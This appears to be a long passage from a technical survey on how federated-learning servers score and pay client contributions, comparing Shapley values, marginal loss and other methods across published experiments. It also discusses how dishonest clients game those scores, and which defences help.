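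In a client-removal test, the server removes clients in order of score, highest first, and measures the accuracy the remaining clients reach after each removal. A steeper fall in accuracy means better scores. The test assumes that good scores identify the clients whose removal lowers accuracy the most. It uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the amounts are right.

| Order of removal | Scores that give this order | Nobody removed | One removed | Two removed |
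|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Shapley value, dataset size, standalone accuracy | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| C, A, B | Marginal loss | 80 | 64 | 50 |

Marginal loss looks better than the other three rules after one removal and worse after two. If utilities had no noise, it would always do best on the first removal, because it picks the client whose absence lowers utility most. The other three rules produce the same curve, although they give client A 44, 60 and 46 percent of the total score.

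### Measuring the distance to a stand-in

Spearman's rank correlation compares each client's position in two rankings:

1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (c(c² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between client i's two positions and c is the number of clients. Like Kendall's correlation, it runs from −1 to 1. With three clients, a random ranking is perfect one time in six, so a high value is weak evidence in a small federation.

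Rankings are enough for choosing clients but not for paying them. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) compares scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 with scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. Both sets rank the clients in the same order, but with a budget of $10,000 the lowest client would receive $100 under the first and $3,200 under the second. Researchers therefore also use the Euclidean distance between two sets of shares (the square root of the summed squared differences), its square, or the largest error for any single client. The next table compares three ways of paying A, B and C with their Shapley shares of 44.2, 32.9 and 22.9 percent.

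| Payment rule | A | B | C | Spearman correlation | Squared distance | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 | 0.043 | 15.8 points |
| Marginal loss, rescaled | 35.7% | 7.1% | 57.1% | −0.5 | 0.191 | 34.2 points |
| Equal pay | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | undefined | 0.023 | 10.8 points |

Dataset size ranks the clients perfectly, but splitting pay by dataset size is further from the Shapley shares than splitting it equally. Any test of scores meant for payment should therefore include equal pay as a baseline.

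Distances reported in different papers are often not comparable, because researchers rescale scores differently. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score from every score, so that none is negative, and then divide by the mean of the results. This turns the Shapley values of A, B and C into 2.04, 0.96 and 0, so C's share of the total falls from nearly a quarter to zero.

*ATR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, measures the cosine similarity between clients' marginal losses and their aggregation weights. For A, B and C, FedAvg's weights score 0.64 and equal weights would score 0.85, so FedAvg's weights are a poorer match for the damage each client's departure would do. The measure is useful for checking weights, but it relies on marginal loss, which undervalues redundant clients.

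### Eight clients, five datasets, one set of conditions

Chen and colleagues tested scoring methods from several families under the same conditions. They used five tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict: 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards, 30,162 census records, 45,211 bank customers, 102,944 matches of the video game Dota 2, and 568,630 card transactions. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing and divided the rest among eight clients.

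Chen and colleagues divided the data among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly cuts a whole into shares. Its parameter α controls how even the shares are, and they used uneven settings between 0.3 and 0.8. With skewed quantities, clients had different numbers of records but the same mix of classes. With skewed labels, they divided each class separately, so both the numbers and the mixes differed. They used a small two-layer network and averaged ten runs for effectiveness and robustness, and three for running time.

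Effectiveness meant a steep client-removal curve. For robustness, one client altered 30 percent of its data by copying records, inventing new ones, shuffling labels or flipping them to the opposite class. The researchers then measured

(score with altered data − original score) / |original score|

Harmful changes should lower a client's score, and copied or invented records should not raise it. A score that falls from 20 to 15 has changed by −25 percent.

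| Method | Removal test, skewed quantities | Removal test, skewed labels | Robustness | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | Best | Best | Strong | Longest |
| Sampled Shapley value, balanced positions | Below exact | Below exact | Strong | Long |
| Exact least core | Below Shapley | Below Shapley | Moderate | Longest |
| Sampled least core | Weak | Below exact | Weaker than exact | Long |
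| Standalone accuracy | Close to Shapley | Moderate | Most consistent | Short |
| Marginal loss | Barely above random removal | Moderate | Weak | Short |
| Shapley value reconstructed each round | Weak | Moderate | Not tested | Short |

Standalone accuracy came close to the exact Shapley value when clients differed only in size, but matched it less well when their class mixes differed. Marginal loss showed the opposite pattern. Its ranking of eight clients with similar data was mostly noise, but removing a client with an unusual class mix caused a drop that the test could detect.

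On the census records, standalone accuracy and the least core did better than the Shapley value once more than half of the clients had been removed, as their curves fell lower. Chen and colleagues discount this because they designed the test to find the top contributors, not the weakest ones. But that part of the curve matters if the server is meant to drop its weakest clients.

Sampling joining orders worked only when it balanced the clients' positions. Random orders with early stopping did little better than random removal under skewed quantities. Giving each client every position equally often, or balancing only the first positions as GTG-Shapley does, gave results between those of random orders and the exact value. In a run with 14 clients on the Dota 2 matches, too many for exact values, the balanced version was the best method under skewed labels. Standalone accuracy did worse in that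 setting, as it had with eight clients.

In the robustness test, no alteration to a client's data raised its standalone score on average. Shapley scores changed little when clients copied or invented records and tended to fall when they shuffled or flipped labels. Marginal loss varied widely and often rose, so some clients scored higher after damaging their own data. Part of this spread probably comes from dividing by a marginal loss close to zero, which turns a small fluctuation into a large percentage.

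The size of a score's change matters as well as its direction. When the researchers raised the altered share from 10 to 70 percent, Shapley scores fell increasingly, while standalone scores fell much less. Standalone accuracy therefore lowers a saboteur's score but leaves most of it intact. Shapley scores had a different weakness. With two or three bad clients instead of one, the penalty for each stayed the same or shrank slightly, because the other bad clients had already weakened many of the coalitions that client could join.

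The running times follow from how much data each method trains on. Beyond the main training run, standalone scoring of eight clients processes the whole dataset once, marginal loss about 7 times, and the exact Shapley value or least core about 127 times. Sampling saved little time because the sampled least core still tested c² · log c coalitions for c clients, or about 133 of the 255 possible with eight clients. Reconstruction took longer than standalone scoring because it tests many models in every round.

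### Replacing accuracy with another utility

Chen and colleagues also computed exact Shapley values with four utilities: test accuracy, number of records, cosine similarity between updates, and replication-resistant volume. They judged each utility by its client-removal curve, which gave accuracy an advantage because they also used it to draw the curves.

When clients were honest, cosine similarity was a strong substitute for accuracy under both kinds of skew. The number of records worked well under skewed quantities but only moderately well under skewed labels. Replication-resistant volume was numerically unstable, so the researchers could test it only on the tic-tac-toe boards, where it did moderately well.

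Cosine similarity was also much faster than accuracy, taking 7 to 21 seconds on the four datasets with timings, compared with 788 to 2,340 seconds. Counting records took less than a second.

These substitutes did worse with bad data. When two of the eight clients flipped labels in 80 percent of their records and the class mixes also differed, cosine similarity was much worse at identifying the important clients, because the combined update was no longer reliable. Record counts and volume don't depend on labels, so they couldn't identify the two clients. When a single client altered 30 percent of its data, cosine similarity detected most label flipping but not invented records. A server without a test set can therefore use cosine similarity if it has other reasons to trust its clients.

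### Images, and a conflicting result on reconstruction

The comparison by Chen and colleagues covers only small networks and yes-or-no questions. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested larger image models with nine clients, repeating each experiment ten times. They retrained the model for every coalition of clients to get exact Shapley values, then compared several methods' rankings with those values. Their test set had equal numbers of images per class.

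| Dataset | Spearman correlation, reconstruction each round | Spearman correlation, marginal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC2019) | 0.990 | 0.741 |
| Brain scans | 0.982 | 0.517 |
| Tissue samples (PatchChameleon) | 0.966 | 0.749 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.996 | 0.483 |

Reconstruction reproduced the exact ranking almost perfectly here, but it found the top clients less reliably in Chen and colleagues' removal tests. The two tests use different stand-ins, models and data, so both results could be right. Clients in the image tests had different class mixes, which makes them easier to tell apart. Because the results conflict, a federation shouldn't assume reconstruction works on its own task. For a small model and eight clients, checking it against exact values takes 255 training runs, and the federation needs to do this only once.

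Marginal loss, measured in a single round, became a less accurate score as federations grew. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with Shapley values from reconstruction fell from 0.79 with six clients to 0.43 with 15. Measuring it later raised the correlation on the tissue samples from 0.31 in round 5 to 0.80 in round 15, because clients are easier to compare once the model has stopped changing quickly.

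Scoring each client with a single cosine similarity gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.21 with the same reference. Cosine similarity did well in Chen and colleagues' tests, but their measure was a Shapley value computed over all coalitions' updates. The formula in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* compares each client's whole model with the shared one. Both contain the same starting model, so all the similarities are probably close to 1 and small errors can change the clients' ranking.

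### When the aggregation rule changes the pay

The tests so far keep the aggregation rule fixed. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) compares eight rules: FedAvg, four variants that add momentum or adaptive step sizes on the server, and three rules that resist outliers (the median, a trimmed mean, and Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours). The experiments covered four image datasets, three degrees of unevenness, three amounts of local training and 70 random seeds, for a total of 20,160 trained federations.

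Three clients shared each of the harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and five shared each of MNIST and FashionMNIST. The clients differed in size but not in class mix, so size is a defensible stand-in for contribution. The server computed Shapley values by reconstruction in each round and gave earlier rounds more weight. For each rule, the researchers stopped scoring after the number of rounds that brought the scores closest to each client's share of the data. A real server couldn't tune its method this way without already knowing the answer, so the results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice.

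Geimer and colleagues also asked how small an error must be to justify scoring at all. Suppose size shares are the truth and come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. With n clients, each share has an average of 1/n and a variance of

(n − 1) / (n²(nα + 1))

Equal pay gives everyone exactly that average, so its expected squared error for one client is the variance. Adding up n clients gives its total expected squared distance from the truth:

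d = (n − 1) / (n²α + n)

For three clients, d is 2/12 = 0.167 at α = 1, where shares are very uneven, and 2/903 = 0.0022 at α = 100, where they are almost equal. A scoring method whose average error is larger than d does worse than equal pay. For a single federation with known sizes, the server can calculate the distance from equal pay directly. It is 0.127 for A, B and C, whose shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent.

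The table gives the average squared distances from the size shares for FedAvg with two local passes over the data.

| Dataset, clients | Scores, α = 1 | Equal pay, α = 1 | Scores, α = 10 | Equal pay, α = 10 | Scores, α = 100 | Equal pay, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 0.037 | 0.167 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.0077 | 0.0022 |
| CIFAR-100, 3 | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.0096 | 0.0022 |
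| MNIST, 5 | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.0118 | 0.0016 |
| FashionMNIST, 5 | 0.036 | 0.133 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.0065 | 0.0016 |

Scoring was much better than equal pay when sizes were very uneven. When they were almost equal, the scores were about four to seven times as far from the truth, and no aggregation rule beat equal pay. The result in the middle case depended on training. On MNIST, using ten local passes instead of two raised the error at α = 10 to 0.022, which was worse than equal pay. No rule was consistently best, but Krum was clearly the worst, with an error of 0.41 on CIFAR-100 at α = 1.

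The average error can be small even when the error for one client is large. At α = 1, the worst-scored client's share of the total reward differed from its size share by about 10 to 13 percentage points on three of the datasets, even under the best rule for each setting. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 5 to 6 points. With a total reward of $100,000, a gap of 12 points is $12,000.

Rewards also differed between aggregation rules for the same clients and data. Switching from FedAvg to another rule could raise or lower one client's share by up to 30 percent of the total reward, and some pairs of rules differed by as much as 50 percent in the three-client federations. Geimer and colleagues argue that a client's reward shouldn't change when its data hasn't. But a different aggregation rule also builds different models for the coalitions, which can legitimately change a client's contribution in a utility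 game. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the ordinary variation between two runs of the same rule.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) provide some of that missing comparison in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They trained five clients on CIFAR-10 and repeated each setting ten times. With very uneven data, GTG-Shapley gave the first client an average share of 20.1 percent under FedAvg, 18.4 percent under FedProx and 18.9 percent under FedNova. FedProx and FedNova are designed for uneven clients. The standard deviation between runs of the same rule was about 2 points, so the differences between rules in this setting were no larger than the variation between runs.

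The same experiment shows why size is a weak stand-in for contribution. One client held 51 percent of the records and another 6 percent, but GTG-Shapley gave every client close to a fifth. Its squared distance from the size shares was 0.14, slightly worse than the 0.13 for equal shares. A cosine-based score adapted from FedAdp came within 0.003 on the same measure. Pejo and colleagues interpret this as GTG-Shapley measuring quality and the cosine-based score measuring quantity. Without retraining the coalitions, nobody can tell whether the clients were equally valuable or GTG-Shapley failed to tell them apart.

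### Averaging over many runs

If scores vary between runs, they can be averaged. In FedRandom, their 2026 follow-up, Geimer and colleagues have the server pick one of five aggregation rules at random in each round. They repeat the whole training 30 times and average the scores. They compared this method in 324 federations with averaging the scores from one run of each of the eight rules.

FedRandom's scores varied at least four times less between runs, and its averages were closer to the size shares in 33 of 36 settings. But averaging removes only random variation. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1 with two local passes, the standard deviation between FedRandom runs was 0.006, while the average Euclidean distance from the size shares was 0.214, so more runs would hardly reduce that distance.

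The break-even bound makes the result less impressive for nearly equal clients. Its square root is an upper limit on equal pay's average Euclidean distance from the size shares. For three clients at α = 100, that limit is 0.047, while FedRandom's distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.342. A federation of similar-sized clients with similar data would run training 30 times and end up further from the size shares than if it had paid everyone the same. At α = 1, where the limit is 0.408, FedRandom beats equal pay.

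### Planting a known fault

Researchers can also damage some clients' data on purpose and check whether the scores fall in the right order. This test assumes only that worse labels make a client less valuable, so it needs no theory of fairness. It can't show whether a method recognizes the value of a client like C, whose data are good but unusual.

Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach tested groups of two to ten clients, giving each successive client a larger share of random labels. On MNIST, every method distinguished better data from worse, but the methods divided the reward very differently. With four clients whose wrong labels ranged from none to 75 percent, the gap between the highest and lowest share of the reward was 98 percentage points for marginal loss summed over the rounds, 42 to 52 for Shapley values computed each round, and 18 for a reputation score that counts only whether a client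 helped. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were 55, about 45 and 11 points, respectively. All of these methods pass a ranking test, so choosing between them means deciding how harshly to punish bad data.

Pejo and colleagues ran a similar test with five clients whose labels were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent random. Under FedAvg, GTG-Shapley gave its highest average score, 21.8 percent, to the client with 75 percent random labels, while the clean client got 20.3 percent. The differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the method essentially failed to rank the clients. The cosine-based score ordered them correctly, from 21.5 percent for the clean client to 17.3 percent for the client with entirely random labels.

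Krum reversed that order. The two clients with the most random labels received the highest cosine-based scores, 21.9 and 21.2 percent, and the clean client received the lowest, 18.8 percent. Krum adopts a single client's update, and Pejo and colleagues suspect that a sound one was hard to identify when nearly every client had some bad labels. If Krum picks a bad update as the reference, clients with similar updates score well. This result is a clearer warning than a statistical difference between rules, because the correct order was known in advance.

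### Language models

Contribution scores have been tested less on large language models than on smaller models. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same schemes for both, including individual scores, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the least core. In Pejo's tests on film reviews, a pretrained encoder turned each text into 512 numbers, and the clients trained only a small classifier on those numbers. Even then, GTG-Shapley and marginal loss did not always agree. The correlated-agreement tests on language models checked whether the method caught free riders and saboteurs, not whether honest clients received the right amounts.

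Exact Shapley values are rarely practical as a reference here. If fine-tuning takes six hours, computing them for eight clients takes about nine weeks. A language model also has many uses, so one accuracy figure captures less of its value. Geimer and colleagues expect unstable scores to become a bigger problem when contributions include specialist knowledge or safer behaviour. Planted faults and a few client removals are still practical tests, and a federation should run them separately for each ability it pays for.

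### A testing procedure

A server can test its scores before it pays anyone, ideally in a trial run with the real clients. The clients' data, the utility and the test set should stay the same throughout, so that differences between scores come from the step being tested.

1. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds and record every client's share. This shows how much of a score is luck. If the server will pay from a single run, the standard deviation between runs is the relevant uncertainty. If it will pay the average of ten runs, the uncertainty is about a third of that.
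2. Repeat all of this with a second aggregation rule that the federation would realistically use. If the shares move by much more than they did between seeds, the members should agree on the rule before training starts.
3. Remove the highest scorer and retrain, then the next two. Do the same from the bottom of the ranking, and once more in random order. Scores that do no better than the random order shouldn't decide who takes part. Accuracy changes smaller than those between seeds don't count as evidence.
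4. Ask one client to shuffle some of its labels in a trial run and check that its score falls.
5. Compare the scores with equal pay, using exact Shapley values as the reference if the model is small enough. If the clients' data differ only in size, use the size shares and the bound.
6. Report a range for each client, with the number of runs behind it.

For ten clients, these tests take 20 training runs: ten for five seeds under each of two rules, nine for the removals, and one for the planted fault. Exact Shapley values would take 1,023. Suppose the ten runs in steps 1 and 2 give A between 40 and 49 percent, B between 27 and 38, and C between 18 and 30. The server can defend paying A the most, but the ranges for B and C overlap, and it should tell both clients this before ranking one above the other.

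## Dishonest clients and updates the server cannot see

Tests with planted faults measure how a score reacts to damage that nobody tries to hide. When payment depends on scores, clients have a reason to hide it. Most research on attacks considers clients that want to ruin the shared model. A client that games its score usually wants a good model as well as a larger share of the reward, so a server that monitors only the model's accuracy may not detect the cheating.

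| Family | What a dishonest client gains | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported information | Pay and weight for data it doesn't have | Updates that don't fit the claimed size | Caps on claimed sizes, proofs of computation |
| Individual evaluation | A high score for an update that imitates the group's | A poor model when the client trains alone | A standalone test before the first round |
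| Utility games | A higher score from fitting the server's test records, or from poor work in trial runs | Gains that vanish on fresh test records | Secret test records, stored updates instead of retraining |
| Shapley value | The same, plus extra pay for entering under several names | Clients with nearly identical updates | Checks on who owns each client |
| Empirical methods | Probably a higher weight from poor work in trials that use little of its data | Very little, since only the client knows what it trained on | Trials that use all of a client's data or none |

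### Entering under two names

In Chen and colleagues' robustness tests, clients that copied some of their own records barely changed their Shapley scores. Copying the whole client has a much larger effect. Suppose B registers again under another name with the same 3,000 records, and the copy adds nothing to a coalition that already includes B.

| Scoring rule | A | B in total | C |
|---|---|---|---|
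| Shapley value, B enters once | 35.3 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Shapley value, B enters twice | 27.5 | 34.3 | 18.2 |
| Banzhaf value, B enters once | 35.5 | 26.5 | 18.5 |
| Banzhaf value, B enters twice | 23.8 | 26.5 | 18.3 |
| Marginal loss, B enters once | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Marginal loss, B enters twice | 10 | 0 | 16 |

Under the Shapley value, B gains 8 points from a second entry, nearly all of them from A, whose data overlap with B's. In any joining order, only the first of B's entries adds anything. With one entry, B joins before both A and C in a third of all orders and adds 50 points in those orders. With two entries, one of them joins before A and C in half of all orders. Three entries would bring B 38.3 points and ten would bring 45.8. As B adds entries, its total approaches 50, the utility it reaches alone.

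The copy can also harm the model. FedAvg would now count 13,000 records, so C's weight would fall from 10 to 7.7 percent.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this manipulation can raise a client's total Shapley value in submodular games, where a client never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller coalition within it. The accuracy table for A, B and C is submodular, but the earlier example with cat and dog photographs is not, because neither client's data is useful without the other's. If the owner of the cat photographs registered twice there, its total Shapley value would fall from 20 to 13.3. Copying therefore raises a client's total when clients' data overlap, but can lower it when their data complement each other.

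A server can look for pairs of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, but honest clients with similar data, such as A and B, also send similar updates. A dishonest client can avoid the check by splitting its data among several clients instead of copying them. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this the shell company attack. In its simulation, two owners have 100 records each, and the second divides its records among two, three or four companies. The task is to separate two classes that barely overlap, so a few dozen records are nearly enough. If every company could train an equally good model alone, the second owner's share of the credit would rise from a half to two thirds, three quarters and four fifths. According to work by Qi and Zhu (2024), cited by Pejo, clients who all split their data to earn more end up with a worse shared model.

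### Why a fixed budget rewards copies

The Banzhaf value seems to solve the problem, since B earns 26.5 points with either one entry or two. Han and colleagues attribute this to a property called 2-efficiency, which means that two clients together receive exactly what they would receive as one merged client. With three entries, B's total would fall to 19.9.

But the copy also lowers A's score, so the three clients' scores add up to 68.5 instead of 80.5. If the server divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores, B's share rises from 32.9 to 38.7 percent. B still gains from the second entry, though less than under the Shapley value, where its share rises from 32.9 to 42.9 percent. Marginal loss does resist the copy after rescaling, because B's share falls from 7.1 percent to zero, but it penalizes honest clients with overlapping data just as heavily.

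*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) proves that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out the full amount and resist copies. If two sellers offer identical data, each must receive half of the money. If the first seller enters again under a new name, there appear to be three identical sellers and each must receive a third, which gives the first seller two thirds. The market can't treat the copy differently, because a third honest seller with the same data would look exactly the same.

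The proof suggests two remedies. The server can hold back part of the budget when clients look alike, or it can find out who the clients are. The second is realistic in a cross-silo federation, where a contract can require each organisation to declare its subsidiaries and enter only once. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) proposes a market that runs in trusted execution environments, where the parties submit encrypted data that only verified code can decrypt. This code could compare the parties' records directly, which an ordinary federated server can't do, but the data would leave their owners, although in encrypted form.

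### Imitating the group

Similarity methods give a higher score to a client whose update resembles everyone else's, so a client with poor data can raise its score by imitating the other updates. In *ACE*, Xu and colleagues tested an attacker that predicts the group's next update from the shared models of earlier rounds and sends that prediction as its own update. The attacker knew the scoring method but had no access to other clients' data or the server's validation set.

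Ten clients trained for 60 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The clients' data were either equal, uneven in size or uneven in the number of classes. The server scored clients with one of five methods: the federated Shapley value, marginal loss, CFFL, the cosine-gradient Shapley value, or the reputation system of Xu and Lyu. The attacker was always the client that scored lowest when all clients were honest. The next table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10, where an equal share would be 10 percent.

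| Clients' data | CFFL, honest | CFFL, attack | Reputation by similarity, honest | Reputation by similarity, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.9% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| Uneven sizes | 8.6% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 19.6% |
| Uneven numbers of classes | 7.9% | 11.5% | 9.6% | 18.9% |

In all six cases, the attacker rose from last place to first or second. CFFL's scores are so close that the attacker's pay would change little, but a server that selects clients by rank would now be more likely to select it. Under the similarity-based reputation, the attacker with a small dataset more than quadrupled its share, and with 50 clients of uneven size, the attacker's share rose from 0.7 to 6.4 percent. The attack also raised scores under the three other methods, including the two that use a validation set to measure marginal contributions.

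The shared model's accuracy did not reveal the attack. Across all methods, datasets and data divisions, it was between 1.4 points lower and 3.8 points higher under attack than with honest training. Accuracy sometimes rose because the forecast replaced a poor update and reflected better data than the attacker's.

Xu and colleagues tried five defences against malicious updates, and even told the server how many attackers there were. On CIFAR-10, no defence identified the attacker in more than two of the 60 rounds, while random guessing would find it in six. Four of the defences look for updates that differ sharply from the rest, and the fifth, Foolsgold, looks for clients that resemble each other too closely. The forecast is neither an outlier nor a near-copy of one client's update.

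A better defence is to have each client train alone before the first round, when there is no shared model to imitate, and test the result. A client with poor data would then produce a poor model. The server can keep this standalone accuracy and question any client whose score later rises far above what that accuracy would suggest. Random audits of training, such as those in TrustFL, address the same problem during later rounds. Gauntlet, which the next section describes, also checks for copied work.

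### Poor work in the trial runs

Some scoring methods need more training runs after the main one. A server that wants to know which parts of a client's data are useful may divide the data into blocks, such as one per region, and ask the clients to retrain on chosen combinations of blocks. The server can't check which records they actually use.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can raise its total Shapley value by sabotaging some of the runs used to compute it. A run counts in a client's favour if it uses a larger fraction of that client's blocks than of all blocks, and against the client if it uses a smaller fraction. Suppose A owns 4 of 12 blocks. A run on six blocks counts in A's favour if three of them are A's, but against A if only one is, so A gains if the second run goes badly. The final model already exists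 when these runs take place, so the cheating doesn't harm it.

Zheng and colleagues tested three federations of three clients each. In the first, three rental companies with data from different regions predicted rents using FedAvg. In the second, a vertical federation, three finance companies held different features of the same bank customers. In the third, three medical institutions had different patients and partly different tests. The data formed 11 or 12 blocks. In each of 90 runs, a randomly chosen client cheated, and the table shows the average increase in that client's score.

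| Scoring rule | Rents | Bank customers | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Marginal loss | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The largest increase, 53,265 percent, is a factor of about 530, not the four orders of magnitude that Zheng and colleagues describe. The percentage is so large partly because the honest marginal loss was only about 0.004, but the score also rose by 1.99 in absolute terms, compared with 0.42 for the Shapley value. Beta Shapley, a semivalue that weights coalition sizes differently, resisted manipulation much better than the other established rules.

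Under the Shapley value, the other clients lose exactly what the attacker gains. In the federation of medical institutions, the other clients' combined score fell by 106%, to below zero. The cheating also misled a server that used the scores to choose data. When the server kept the two highest-scoring blocks in the rent data, the new model reached 89.9% accuracy with honest scores and 83.5% with manipulated ones.

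### Truth-Shapley and what it gives up

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, Truth-Shapley, works in two steps:

1. It computes an ordinary Shapley value for each client as a whole, from runs in which every client uses all its data or none.
2. It divides each client's score among its own blocks, according to how much each block adds to that client's score.

The first step of Truth-Shapley removes the incentive to cheat. A client can't influence the runs that leave it out, and a better result in any run that includes it raises its score, so it does best by training on the best data it has. In the second step, cheating only moves credit between the client's own blocks. Truth-Shapley also needs fewer runs. Three clients with four blocks each need 175, while the ordinary Shapley value of 12 separate blocks needs 4,095.

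Unlike the Shapley value, Truth-Shapley can give identical blocks different scores if they belong to different clients. It still guarantees equal scores for equal clients and for equal blocks that belong to the same client. It may also choose slightly worse data when everyone is honest. With eight blocks of the rent data, the model reached 92.5% accuracy using Truth-Shapley and 93.4% using the honest Shapley value.

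The proof assumes that each client believes its real data produce the best model, so it doesn't cover a client that wants to poison the shared model as well as raise its score. Truth-Shapley also doesn't stop B from registering twice, since its first step is the ordinary Shapley value, which would give B the same 34.3 points.

A federation that scores only whole clients already satisfies the first step. Reconstruction avoids the problem differently, because the server reuses the same update from a client in every coalition instead of requesting new ones. Empirical methods like FedCCEA are probably more exposed because their trials vary how much data each client uses. A client could make its data look more valuable by training badly whenever it is supposed to use few records.

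### Fitting the test set, or attacking a rival

Even with reconstruction, a client can still design its one update to manipulate the score. Pejo and colleagues tested two such attacks with five clients, using FedAvg for training and GTG-Shapley and marginal loss for scoring. They assumed a strong attacker that knew the scoring method, had access to the server's validation set and saw the honest updates before the server combined them. An eavesdropper on the network or a client that hosts the server could see those updates.

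In the first attack, on the Adult census records, the client tries to raise its own score. Attacking in a single round raised that round's GTG-Shapley score by 76 to 160 percent when clients had similar data, and by 54 to 68 percent when they had uneven data. Its marginal loss score rose by 155 to 214 percent in the third and fourth rounds. Most of these increases were statistically significant.

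The attack also lowers the shared model's loss, so Pejo and colleagues suggest that the client may deserve its higher score. That is too generous if the client has simply fitted its update to the validation records, since the improvement may not carry over to new data. The attack worked only with the full validation set, so the best defence is to keep those records secret. The server can still publish the mix of classes in advance, and it can check the final scores on a second set never used for scoring.

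In the second attack, one client tries to lower a particular rival's score. On FashionMNIST, a single round of attack changed the rival's GTG-Shapley score by 17 to 31 percent when clients had similar data and by 2 to 12 percent when their data was uneven. The attacker needed only 1 to 3 percent of the validation set. But the attacker's own score fell by more than its rival's in every case, so the attack makes sense only for a client that cares more about harming a competitor than about its own reward. Repeating the attack over many rounds makes the model's loss grow without limit, which ordinary monitoring would catch.

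Defences against sabotage can distort scores too. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients similar data and had one of them flip its labels. The cosine-based score ranked the saboteur last under FedAvg, Krum and Zeno, an aggregation rule that drops the updates that do least to reduce the loss on trusted data. GTG-Shapley gave the saboteur 19.2 percent of the total score under FedAvg, 19.8 under Krum and 21.0 under Zeno, where the saboteur ranked first. The differences between these shares are well within the variation between runs, but GTG-Shapley clearly failed to single out the saboteur. Pejo and colleagues explain that when the aggregation rule suppresses a harmful update, the coalitions that include it no longer look worse.

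Geimer and colleagues note that scores vary considerably between aggregation rules, so a client that helps choose the rule may not need to attack to raise its score. The members should therefore agree on the rule before anyone knows which one favours them.

### What remains under secure aggregation

Nearly every defence so far requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In each round, the server knows only the old shared model and the new one. A client knows both of these and its own update, so it can work out two more models, one with only its own update and one with everyone's except its own. With nine clients, this gives models for 20 of the 512 possible coalitions, and the server can test only two of them itself.

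Jaramillo Velez and colleagues designed two scores that use only these 20 coalitions. Both require the server to send its test set to every client. In each round, every client tests its own two models and reports the results.

The first score, Fair-Private, takes the average of a client's marginal loss and its utility alone:

αᵢ = ½ · [v(all) − v(all except i)] + ½ · v(i alone)

The server rescales these averages to add up to v(all). For A, B and C, the averages of 35, 26 and 18 become 35.4, 26.3 and 18.2, which are almost exactly the Shapley values. With three clients, Fair-Private leaves out only what a client adds to a single other client, and in this example that amount is on average close to what the formula already gives. In larger federations, Fair-Private ignores many more coalitions.

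A null player still scores zero, and equal clients score equally. But each client reports its own result, so a dishonest client can report a better one. Proofs of correct computation, like those for self-reported scores, could prevent this.

The second score, Everybody-Else, is meant to work without such proofs. Client j reports how well the group does without it:

rⱼ = ½ · [v(all) − v(j alone)] + ½ · v(all except j)

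With N clients, client i's score is the sum of everyone else's reports, divided by (N − 1)². The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to v(all). In the example, A, B and C report 45, 54 and 62. A's score is (54 + 62) / 4 = 29, or 28.8 after rescaling.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 35.3 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Fair-Private | 35.4 | 26.3 | 18.2 |
| Everybody-Else, honest reports | 28.8 | 26.6 | 24.6 |
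| Everybody-Else, C halves its report | 26.2 | 23.4 | 30.5 |

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that no client's report enters its own score, but the proof covers the score only before rescaling. If C halves its report, the scores of A and B fall while its own stays the same. Rescaling to a fixed budget again gives a client whatever its rivals lose, so C moves from last place to first. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues recognise that clients can lower each other's scores, and suggest using the median of the reports or checking for unusual ones. In a test on brain scans with six clients, a single client's report accounted for 13 to 31 percent of another client's score.

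There is some evidence that such checks can work. In the peer-to-peer network of Anada and colleagues, clients also score each other. In tests with 25 clients, the check caught every client that misreported alone and raised no false alarms. When three, five or seven clients conspired to inflate each other's scores, it caught them all but also replaced some honest clients' reports with estimates. Anada and colleagues have not measured how much this distorts the honest clients' scores.

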